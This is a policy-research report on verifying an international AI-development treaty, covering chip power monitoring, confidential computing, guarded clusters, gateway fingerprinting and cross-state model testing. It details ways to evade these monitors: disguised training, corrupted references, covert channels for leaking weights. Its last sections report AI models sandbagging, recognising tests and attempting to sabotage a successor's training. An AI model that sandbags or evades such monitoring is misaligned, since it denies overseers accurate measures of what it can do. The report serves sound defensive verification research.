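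The researchers made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, although it hadn't been trained on the one being tested. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, until the researchers added a rule that looks specifically for the weight update. Detection then rose to at least 98%. They wrote that rule after seeing the disguise succeed, so the improvement doesn't show how well the method would detect a new disguise. But the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful one would make a violator's chips less useful.

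The probe needs physical access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp think it would probably need continuous monitoring on site. All their recordings came from a single chip.

### Recording what is allowed

Both classifiers learn what forbidden work looks like, so a violator can try to evade them by making that work look different. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested that inspectors instead record the signals of permitted work and later investigate anything that departs from them. A violator would then have to imitate a particular declared workload, which is harder than hiding the signs of training.

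*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a current probe on one H200 could detect undeclared training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model (168 million weights), ran it or stood ready to run it. He fitted his detector only to recordings of the permitted work, which was reading prompts, generating answers and idling, so it had no examples of training. It still flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under each disguise he tried.

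Kimpson then ran the detector as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. Over a day of recordings, he scored 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, and the monitor detected all of them. That count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the median delay before the alarm was 3.0 seconds. During 8.8 hours of permitted work, the monitor raised one false alarm.

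These results are better than those of the two classifiers, but the tests were easier in some ways. Kimpson did not include the kind of disguise that most reduced detection in the earlier studies, or let the operator adapt to his detector. The margin was also thin. On the detector's scale of unfamiliarity, permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

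The scores of all types of undeclared work overlap, so an alarm shows only that the chip did something unexpected. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared scientific-style calculations. Those alarms are correct if operators must declare everything, but inspectors would still have to find out what had happened. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation.

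The method depends on the reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, false alarms will soon reveal the mistake. When idling was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Other faults are much more dangerous because they produce no warning. With one faulty reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Kimpson found that an operator could also cause a silent failure by corrupting the recordings.

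He proposes that inspectors control the recording, spread it over several days and regularly test the monitor with training they know about. A reference recorded on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The tests have to resemble the hidden work that worries inspectors, because a damaged monitor may still recognise ordinary training but miss training that is better hidden.

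### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm every 8.8 hours seems tolerable for a single chip, but 100,000 chips, each with such a monitor, would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or about three a second.

Even that figure is very uncertain. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came during that time. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarms during declared inference, but that lasted less than half an hour, so the result is compatible with as many as 6.3 alarms an hour, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips. The telemetry classifier could also produce many false alarms. If it mistakes 3% of other work for training, it will wrongly flag about 3,000 of every 100,000 chips that are not training at any given moment.

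Inspectors would therefore have to combine the signals and ignore isolated alarms. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds and false alarms on different chips are unrelated. At 11,400 false alarms an hour, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be giving one at any moment, and the number would rarely go above 50. A secret run on 1,000 chips would set off up to 1,000 more alarms, so inspectors could investigate only when more than 100 chips gave alarms at once, and would almost never do so without cause. But false alarms may well be related. A software update or a change in how customers use the service could set off thousands of monitors at once, and an experiment on one chip can't show how often that would happen.

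Another option is to put one power meter on the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from such a meter's readings. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together, so the facility's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The detector follows this rhythm as it drifts, using a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough.

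When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector identified at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an honest facility checked every five minutes would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a full day's evidence worked much better. The best of eight disguises concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but at least 87% of the disguised runs could be detected within a day, with only one false alarm per thousand runs. In small-scale training experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to achieve the same result, so a violator who used it would need more hidden chips or more time.

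However, this study used only simulated power data, from a facility that devoted 90% of its AI power to one job, either training or inference. A secret run that used a small part of a large data centre would produce a much weaker rhythm, yet even 1% of a 100,000-chip site is 1,000 chips. Other work that repeats about once a second could also cause false alarms.

The experiments were thus much smaller than the clusters that a treaty would cover. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, and a model with a trillion is about 6,000 times larger. Of the physical experiments, only Rahman and Tajdari's used several chips together, and they used at most eight. Their results give some reason for optimism, since the traffic between chips provided additional evidence and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used more than one chip. It is unknown whether this holds for thousands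 of chips.

A commercial data centre also does far more kinds of permitted work than Kimpson's chip did. It might run dozens of models for customers whose demands change hourly, and inspectors would need a reference recording for every declared workload. Kimpson did not test how the number of recordings grows, or whether one probe can cover several chips.

### Switching the chips off

A cruder method is to use the slow cables the draft treaty suggests, which would let chips serve customers but not train large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Better methods of distributed training would weaken this barrier, and a group of 128 chips can still train a model by itself. If each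 chip ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed, the group would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

Inspectors can verify that chips are switched off, the draft treaty's last resort, much more easily than they can verify what running chips are doing. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, an idle A100 still drew 63 to 96 watts. An unplugged chip draws nothing, so any meter reading above zero is suspicious, and inspectors don't have to interpret a pattern of power use. Thermal cameras could confirm that the racks are cold, and ordinary cameras could show whether anyone has touched the cables.

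Unplugged chips would still need continuous monitoring, because someone could plug them back in or move them. Chips without power can't respond to location checks, so inspectors would have to count them regularly or seal them in place. The draft treaty allows either on-site inspectors or another approved method for this monitoring.

The main drawback of switching off chips is losing the work they were doing. At about $30,000 per H100, 10,000 idle chips represent $300 million of equipment, before counting lost income. Switching off a whole building would also stop computing that has nothing to do with AI. Cutting power only to the AI chips would avoid this but give inspectors more cables to watch. Scher and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons to keep running services such as existing versions of ChatGPT. They think allowing this would encourage countries to join the agreement,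 because a country could keep its chips running for as long as supervisors could show that their use was safe.

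## What equipment could rival states both trust?

Inspectors can use a meter and a camera to confirm that chips are off. Methods that let the chips keep running need more elaborate equipment, and two states that expect each other to cheat have to agree on it. The verifier must be able to trust the measurement even though the inspected party might have rigged the device, and the inspected party must be confident that the verifier hasn't bugged it to reveal more than the agreed result. Each side therefore has good reason to refuse a device that the other built on its own.

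In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their arms mainly because of a trade-off in monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons programmes to show that it is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. In AI, a verifier with unrestricted access to a data centre could check almost any rule, but it could also copy the models.

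Daley requires that evidence of compliance be separable from secret information. A device would therefore have to prove to the verifier that a developer kept the rule without revealing the developer's secrets, which include its weights, data and code, and often what its models can do.

### Security features inside the chip

Some AI chips already have features that could do part of this. Vendors built them for customers who want to process private data on somebody else's computer. On Nvidia's recent chips, these features work roughly as follows, according to Baker and colleagues and to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

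1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the chip. No software can read the key, and neither can the computer that hosts the chip.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that the vendor has approved its firmware. The chip should refuse to run anything else at that level.
3. The chip signs a report on its own configuration, and the host computer's Intel or AMD processor adds a report of its own. This signed evidence is called attestation.
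4. A checking service compares the reports with a list of known good values.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends the keys that unlock its data and model. The hardware then keeps them hidden from the machine's owner while the chip works on them, which is called confidential computing.

Two states could use the same features to share information for a single purpose. The inspected party would supply an encrypted model and the verifier an encrypted set of tests. Both would read the testing program's code beforehand. The chip would run only that program, then sign the result. Because the inspected party can't see the tests, it might worry that they are designed to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues would therefore restrict the output to something very small, such as "pass" or "fail", and have the program block direct access to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tried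 this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

A chip could also sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. A limited version of this already exists as open-source software. For a treaty, secure boot would have to make the chip issue a certificate for every job. Otherwise, a developer could discard any that revealed a violation. The chip's software would also have to recognise weights and data that the operator had disguised, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Ordinary attestation usually happens once, at start-up, and shows what software the chip started with, but not what the owner then did with it.

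### Who holds the keys

Nvidia puts the signing key into the chip, approves the firmware and runs the service that checks the evidence. A bank renting a server may be happy with this, since it has no reason to think Nvidia is working with the cloud company against it.

Between the United States and China, the same arrangement requires one government to trust a company under the other's jurisdiction. Suppose Chinese inspectors want to check an American data centre full of Nvidia chips. If Nvidia had kept copies of the signing keys, or if Washington had ordered it to approve special firmware, the chips could produce valid signatures on false statements. If the data centre were in China, American inspectors might trust the chips, but the Chinese operator would worry about what else the hardware was sending out. Huawei's chips would raise the same problem with the roles reversed.

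Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to revoke the vendor's authority over firmware and give it to the verifier. That would not reveal a copied key or a hidden circuit. Looking for hidden circuits would require the vendor to disclose its design and the other side to scan finished chips and compare them with it. Nobody has a complete method for that comparison. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, who found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

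Researchers have repeatedly broken similar hardware protections, sometimes on small budgets, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips or the next generation will be robust. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. They calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### What the chips supported in 2026

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. According to the survey, confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips. If so, it could not yet be used for any large training run.

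That claim, from an April 2025 report, was already out of date. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists modes that protect several chips at once for the H100, H200 and B200. Nvidia's other product pages give the size of the protected groups.

| Nvidia system | Largest protected group | Protection of the links between chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | 8 chips | Not encrypted in the 8-chip mode |
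| B200 and B300 servers | 8 chips | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 chips (one rack) | Nvidia describes protection across the whole rack |

Nvidia left encryption between chips out of the H100 and H200 to improve performance. It calls the Rubin rack the first to protect a whole rack as one unit. It also lists confidential computing as unavailable on its older Grace processor, which hosts the AI chips in the previous generation of racks. Many of the largest AI systems run on those racks.

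The loss of speed from encryption seems tolerable. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance on B300 chips. In its own tests on a model with 397 billion weights, throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average of about 4% over 14 settings. These figures are for inference only. The slowdown could be larger or smaller in training, where the chips exchange far more data.

Frontier training runs use far more than 72 chips. Nvidia is working with the company Noetra on a Japanese site with 27,500 Rubin chips, or about 382 racks. To certify a run across the whole site, someone would have to combine the evidence from all the racks into one statement about the run. By 2025 Huawei, Google and Graphcore had also introduced or announced some form of confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues.

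The technical limit in Ansari's survey has therefore risen from one chip to at least eight, and to 72 on the newest racks. Ansari still seems right that the technology needs more research before a treaty could rely on it, because protecting more chips together doesn't give a rival any more reason to trust the company that holds the keys.

### A separate guard for each chip

If the AI chip is too complicated to trust, the parties could put a simpler processor beside it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a security system called FlexHEG, in which each AI chip, or a small group of them, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chips and everything outside the enclosure, so it could read all the data and instructions passing in or out.

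The guarantee processors in a data centre could pool what they recorded and sign one short statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. The exact number, the code and the data would stay in the data centre. If someone tried to open an enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key and other secrets. It could also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip so that nobody could use the chip again.

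The guarantee processor doesn't need to be fast at AI work, so its designers can put security first. They would publish the whole design for both sides to study. Baker and colleagues want both states to use identical monitoring equipment, including this processor. A state that planted a weakness in the shared design would also have it in its own data centres, though it would have the advantage of knowing about it.

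Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Under the FlexHEG proposal, all interested states would monitor production, and engineers would take apart some finished components to compare them with the plans. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning every device and dismantling a random sample. AI chips pose the same problem, but both sides could deliberately keep these components simple.

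The proposal names two existing open-source designs for security chips, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points for the guarantee processor. The enclosure that could resist a determined state and the software that turns raw chip operations into reliable claims still need to be developed. States would then have to manufacture a guarantee processor and an enclosure for every AI server, and possibly for every chip. The designers expect that achieving a high standard of physical security and developing sophisticated checking methods could take several years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be present in enough chips.

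An early version could guard a whole server with a custom network card and the chips' existing security features. Locks, seals and cameras would replace the special enclosure. The designers accept that rivals could not fully trust this system, partly because no one would have supervised production of the chips. They see it as a temporary measure while states develop something better.

Ansari raises two objections to the full design. If an attacker defeats the guarantee processor, nothing else in the enclosure protects the evidence. There are also no published figures on how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

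FlexHEG could also block forbidden work. For example, the AI chip might stop unless its guarantee processor received approved firmware every three months. States may be less willing to install equipment that could shut down their data centres. To address this, the proposal would either require several states to approve any rule change or limit the equipment to reporting, with no enforcement. Rivals are more likely to accept the reporting version because it gives nobody new power over the other side's computers.

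### A data centre that both sides guard

The parties could avoid the need for new chips by controlling the building where the checks run. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that both sides secure. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines, so it has reason to believe their results. The inspected party controls the room around them and checks everything that leaves. Nothing should get out except the agreed verdict, so the inspected party can put its model and data on the machines.

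The inspected party would have to block radio signals, perhaps by building the room as a metal cage, and control every cable. It would supervise the operators while they worked, to check that their screens showed only what they should, and search them for storage devices as they left. Someone could still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues point out that a developer already runs that risk when it keeps secrets in its own data centre.

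This option needs the least new manufacturing. The servers, shielding and cameras are all ordinary products, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience working under escort. States would need only a few such sites, because each would repeat only samples of the work done elsewhere. Even so, in 2025 Baker and colleagues listed building these clusters as an open task, along with designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures.

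The weak point is that the developer's most valuable files enter a rival's computers. If the shielding failed or the inspected party missed a transmitter, the rival could obtain all of those files. The computers also couldn't go back to the verifier afterwards, since they might still hold copies. The inspected party would presumably insist on keeping the computers in the room or destroying their memory.

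The cluster also shows only what happens when its own machines repeat a piece of work, so the verifier still needs evidence that the work it receives is what the big data centre did.

### The same check on both sides' machines

To repeat a computation closely, a verifier will often need the same type of chip that the inspected party used. If that chip came from a factory in the rival's country, the verifier loses the advantage of using its own machines. One option is to run every check at least twice, on equipment that each side trusts, and accept the result only if the runs agree. Cankaya's sealed room, with its three separate clusters, works this way.

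A hidden circuit in one side's chips could not produce a false pass by itself, because the other side's machine would give a different result. But either side could block a true pass by making its own machine give the wrong answer. The third cluster in Cankaya's design would at least suggest where to look for the fault, though governments would still end up arguing over a disputed check.

Baker and colleagues discuss several ways to make the comparison work across different hardware. The developer could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips. A rigged chip would then have to give nearly the same answers as an honest chip of another make, and identical answers where the program leaves no room for rounding differences. The verifier could also model how fast the rival's chip should run and how much power it should draw, then look for unexplained differences. It could also imitate the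 rival's chip in software. One expert told them that this takes about 10,000 times as much computation, so one second of work would take nearly three hours on equally fast hardware. That could be practical for an occasional spot check but not for whole segments of a training run.

Each country already has AI chips that it trusts more than the other's, so neither would have to manufacture much. They still lack software that reliably converts the work from one make of chip to the other, and an agreed tolerance for the small differences between the chips' results. Comparing the results does not protect the developer's secrets, because each machine holds the developer's files. Both machines would therefore have to stand in a guarded room like the one just described.

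### Fingerprints without a shared processor

The fingerprinting design by Cankaya and colleagues addresses the missing link between the guarded room and the big data centre. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit where data enters and leaves an AI cluster. Like the taps in Cankaya's larger system, it would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The two sides would not have to agree to trust any single processor in the device.

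The design relies on passive optical splitters, simple pieces of glass fibre that send part of the light in a cable down a second cable. This lets someone read a copy of the traffic without being able to change it. Each side contributes its own processors to the device and uses splitters to watch what the other side's processors do.

For outgoing traffic, the device has three jobs.

- It removes places where the operator could hide a message. Internet data travels in packets, which carry technical fields such as port numbers as well as their contents. A unit called a warden overwrites the fields that the operator could choose freely. It also holds packets briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code.
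- It produces random numbers that neither side controls. The warden needs them to fill some of the fields, and whoever chose them could use them as a code. Each side's generator therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as one side chose honestly.
- It hashes the contents. The verifier supplies the processor for this, and the operator checks its output through a splitter on the outgoing cable. The operator also adds a unit that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's processor is using it to send messages.

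A hash hides long texts much better than short ones. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could calculate all 200,000 hashes in advance and look up which token matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one chip with the speed of a Bitcoin-mining processor could work out most meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They propose hashing more traffic at a time, such as 100 packets, to make guessing impractical.

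The operator has to store the traffic to be able to answer questions about it later. For a cluster of 100,000 chips with a deliberately wasteful data format, this could come to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. A more efficient format would cut the amount of data by orders of magnitude.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. When a verifier recomputes an answer to check it, it has to allow for small rounding differences, so the operator can sometimes choose between two acceptable tokens. Those choices can hide about 0.1 bits of information per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a little over two days.

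This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator controls all the answers. Exact repetition would close the channel, and Cankaya and colleagues say the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's calculations repeatable with little apparent loss of speed. Other channels are far smaller. For example, if the operator faked hardware failures at the normal rate, it could send about 1,000 bits a day.

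Even 1,000 bits would be enough for a password or a short instruction. The device stops large secret results from leaving the cluster, but it does not prevent secret work inside or limit hidden messages coming in. Inspectors would still need some way to account for the chips' time. They would also have to guard the whole site, because the scheme fails if the operator has another way to send data out, such as a hidden radio or signals sent along the power lines.

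Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The parts are available, and engineers have already built wardens for links of 100 gigabits a second. The design's processors are programmable chips that the buyer configures after manufacture, so a saboteur in the factory would not know what circuit a chip would contain.

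A data centre would need relatively few such devices because they sit at its boundary. By contrast, Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring inside clusters could require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions. Those taps would also have to read the traffic between chips, and the encryption on Nvidia's newer servers could interfere with this. The operator would then have to hand over the keys or switch off the encryption, and either could weaken its protection against spies.

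### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace all this equipment for checking a declared run. The developer would first publish commitments to its data, starting weights and final weights, which work much like hashes. It would then express every training step as equations and produce a proof that the committed data and weights satisfy them. The verifier could check the proof on its own computer without learning the data or the weights. Forging a proof would require breaking the cryptography, so it would not matter whose chips produced the proof.

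The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Proving one pass through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds. For a text of 2,000 tokens, the pass itself requires about 5 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 chip can do in roughly 0.4 seconds at 40% of its peak speed. The proof therefore took about 1,900 times as long as the pass itself would take.

If the same ratio held for training, a run of 10^24 FLOP that takes 1,000 H100s about 29 days would take the same chips about 150 years to prove. Proving a random 0.1% of the steps would still take almost twice as much computation as the whole run. The real ratio for training could be better or worse, since training includes steps that inference does not and better methods may appear. Ansari notes that Shavit had already judged these proofs too inefficient for large runs.

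Even a cheap proof would cover only the runs that a developer declared, so the verifier would still need to watch the chips.

### Can the signal be separated from the secret?

How well a design meets Daley's demand depends partly on how much information reaches the verifier. A "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit. A thousand verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12. A verifier that receives only verdicts cannot reconstruct the weights, even if it designs its questions to extract them. The larger danger is that the equipment leaks information other than the verdicts.

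| Design | What the verifier should receive | How a secret could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own security features | A signed report or test result | The vendor built in a hidden way to read the data |
| FlexHEG | A signed summary for the whole run | Someone defeats the enclosure or the guarantee processor |
| Jointly guarded cluster, with one or several sets of machines | A verdict | A machine or operator carries data out of the room |
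| Fingerprinting | Hashes, and the times at which they arrive | The number of hashes may show how busy the cluster is |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof of one agreed statement | The agreed statement is itself sensitive |

Zero-knowledge proofs meet the demand best in theory, but they require too much computation for frontier training. Among the practical designs, fingerprinting combined with a jointly guarded cluster seems the most promising. The hashes commit the developer to a record of its computation without revealing it, and the cluster checks a few samples to reach a verdict. Both parts use mostly existing components, and neither requires a state to trust its rival's processors. But nobody has built the combination, and its secrecy would depend on guards and shielding as much as on cryptography. FlexHEG might eventually be neater, since the data would never have to leave the developer's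 own hardware, but states would need years to develop and install it.

No equipment can check some rules without exposing a secret, because the secret is the very thing the verifier has to learn. Proving that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP reveals little. But if a rule forbids models that can break into well-defended computer networks, a rival learns from a "fail" that the developer has a powerful weapon, and from a "pass" that this model is not one. Other rules depend on facts that the hardware cannot detect. The FlexHEG proposal gives the example of a model that searches for flaws in a computer system, where the computation is the same whether its owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

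Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies in its original form to military data centres. A state may want to hide where such a site is, how many chips it has and when they are busy. Installing a gateway there would reveal the location, and guarding the building would reveal much of the rest. A commercial developer has much less to lose, since its data centres are often already public knowledge.

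## When can one state rely on another's model evaluations?

Secure equipment could let one state test another's model without either side revealing its secrets. But even if nobody tampers with the test, it may not accurately measure what it is meant to.

A state can rely on a rival's evaluation only if the developer submitted the model it really uses and the testers had enough access and skill to find out what that model can do. The developer must not have seen the questions beforehand, and the testers must not have been able to copy the weights. Both states must also draw the same conclusion from the score.

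### Is it the same model?

The simplest way for a state to cheat is to submit a weaker model for testing than the one it deploys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests having chips hash the model's weights and the code that runs them, once during the test and again in deployment, so that inspectors can compare the two signed hashes. In 2024 the paper described the problem as solved in principle but estimated that a usable version of this check was one to four years away.

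Requiring hashes to match would also flag many honest developers. Companies often modify a model between outside testing and release, and they may round its weights to make it cheaper to run. Either change produces a different hash. Developers could instead keep a signed record of every change to show that the deployed model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, so even a small change to the weights can make a model much riskier. A stricter agreement would require a new test after each change.

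Without secure chips, testers could put the same questions to the public service and see whether the score has changed. If the tested model answered 60% of the questions correctly, they would need about 770 questions in each round for a change of five percentage points to exceed twice the standard error. Even then, two different models can get the same score. The company might also recognise the testers and send their questions to the approved model, so the testers should use ordinary customer accounts. Karvonen and colleagues' token-by-token comparison is more sensitive, but the checker needs a copy of the weights.

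None of this covers models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise from internal use, often long before release. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, gives the example of a model that tries to sabotage its successor's training. An agreement would have to count internal use as deployment, and inspectors would need to know which models the company's chips were running.

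### What each level of access allows

Testers can learn more as the developer gives them more access, but each step also exposes more of the developer's secrets.

| Access | What testers can do | What they might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | Measure what ordinary users can get from the model | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| Queries without safeguards, with the model's written reasoning | Measure abilities the public version refuses to use, and look for signs that the model has noticed the test | Underperformance that the reasoning does not reveal |
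| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Bring out abilities that the model has not displayed | Abilities that the testers did not think to look for |
| The weights | Study the model's internal calculations and run tests in private | How the developer uses the model |
| Logs, training records and staff | See how the model behaves at work and how well the company monitors it | Anything the company keeps out of the records |

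METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had roughly the second level of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up its own software for running the model, and answers to a questionnaire. METR does not list fine-tuning access or the weights among what it received.

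When a state tests a rival's model by sending it queries, the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can record the questions and train the next model to answer them. Testers would therefore have to assume they could use each question only once. If they had the weights, they could keep their questions private, but they could also keep a copy of the model. States are unlikely to give a rival that opportunity, so proposals rely on jointly guarded rooms or confidential computing.

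Those facilities work best when both sides have approved a fixed testing program. When testers fine-tune a model, they choose each experiment after seeing the last result, so the two sides would need to agree on what code the testers may run and what they may see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that it might be simpler to have inspectors work in a data centre both sides trust.

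Testers also have to protect themselves against outsiders. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers first stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An inspectorate that held several governments' secret tests would be a much more attractive target.

### When allied institutes tested the same model

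The best evidence on whether governments can agree about a test comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). China is not a member.

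The International Network of AI Safety Institutes deliberately made its first exercise, in late 2024, easy. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0).

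| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes' mathematics scores differed because their software set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different methods to extract the final number. They found the cause by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. Rival states that exchanged only final scores would probably not have resolved the discrepancy.

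The gap in reading had a different cause. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Differences in elicitation produced a gap of more than nine points, even though the test was simple and all three teams could examine the model freely.

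The third exercise tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Neither China nor the United States is on the list, although one test used software from the American institute.

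In the part that Singapore led, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Mandarin. The tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two other models and human annotators judged the results. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of pass-or-fail verdicts, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin they were stricter. The humans did not always agree with one another either. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

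The other part covered hacking. The EU's AI Office ran the tests with Britain and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models ten attempts at each task. In one set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the tasks, and the other model did so on 57%. A rule that counts one success in ten as proof of an ability would therefore give a much higher score than a rule that averages the attempts.

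A state could use some testing choices to make a model look weak. When the teams raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on those 79 tasks fell by about 39%. The test environment also had faults, and Seah and colleagues found signs of them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A state that wanted its model to pass a safety test could leave such faults in place and claim they were accidental.

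In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators apply the same scoring rules to every model. They may vary the instructions if they want to know the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves tests of agents and attempts to break safeguards to other documents. A treaty would need agreement on all of these. Members of the network also have their own aims. CAISI (2026), the American institute, says it will continue to advocate for US interests there.

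The science behind the tests is also immature. MIRI's *Summary* of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from March 2026, says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's settings. Shared methods would help two states get the same score, but that score could still be a poor predictor of how the model behaves in use.

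### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs worse than it can. Developers can also train a model to sandbag, which may be the greater danger for a treaty because a state could do it on purpose.

Some models in the joint exercise detected that their surroundings were simulated. When asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, one agent complied, then advised using "such simulations" responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English across the two agents. They attribute many of these to unrealistic tools, though some seemed to have other causes.

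Needham and colleagues measured this ability more directly in 2025 by asking models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at this. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but METR did not measure how much this changed the model's behaviour.

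Sandbagging is hard to detect from a model's answers alone. In a 2025 experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and others, one team trained some of five models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Questioning failed because the altered models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Fine-tuning on a single correct example consistently restored their full performance, but it sometimes improved the unaltered models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

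The possibility of sandbagging is a strong argument for giving testers fine-tuning access. If an agreement depends only on how capable a model is, testers don't have to prove that the model sandbagged. They can fine-tune it and use the higher score. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence about a model's capabilities than a high score.

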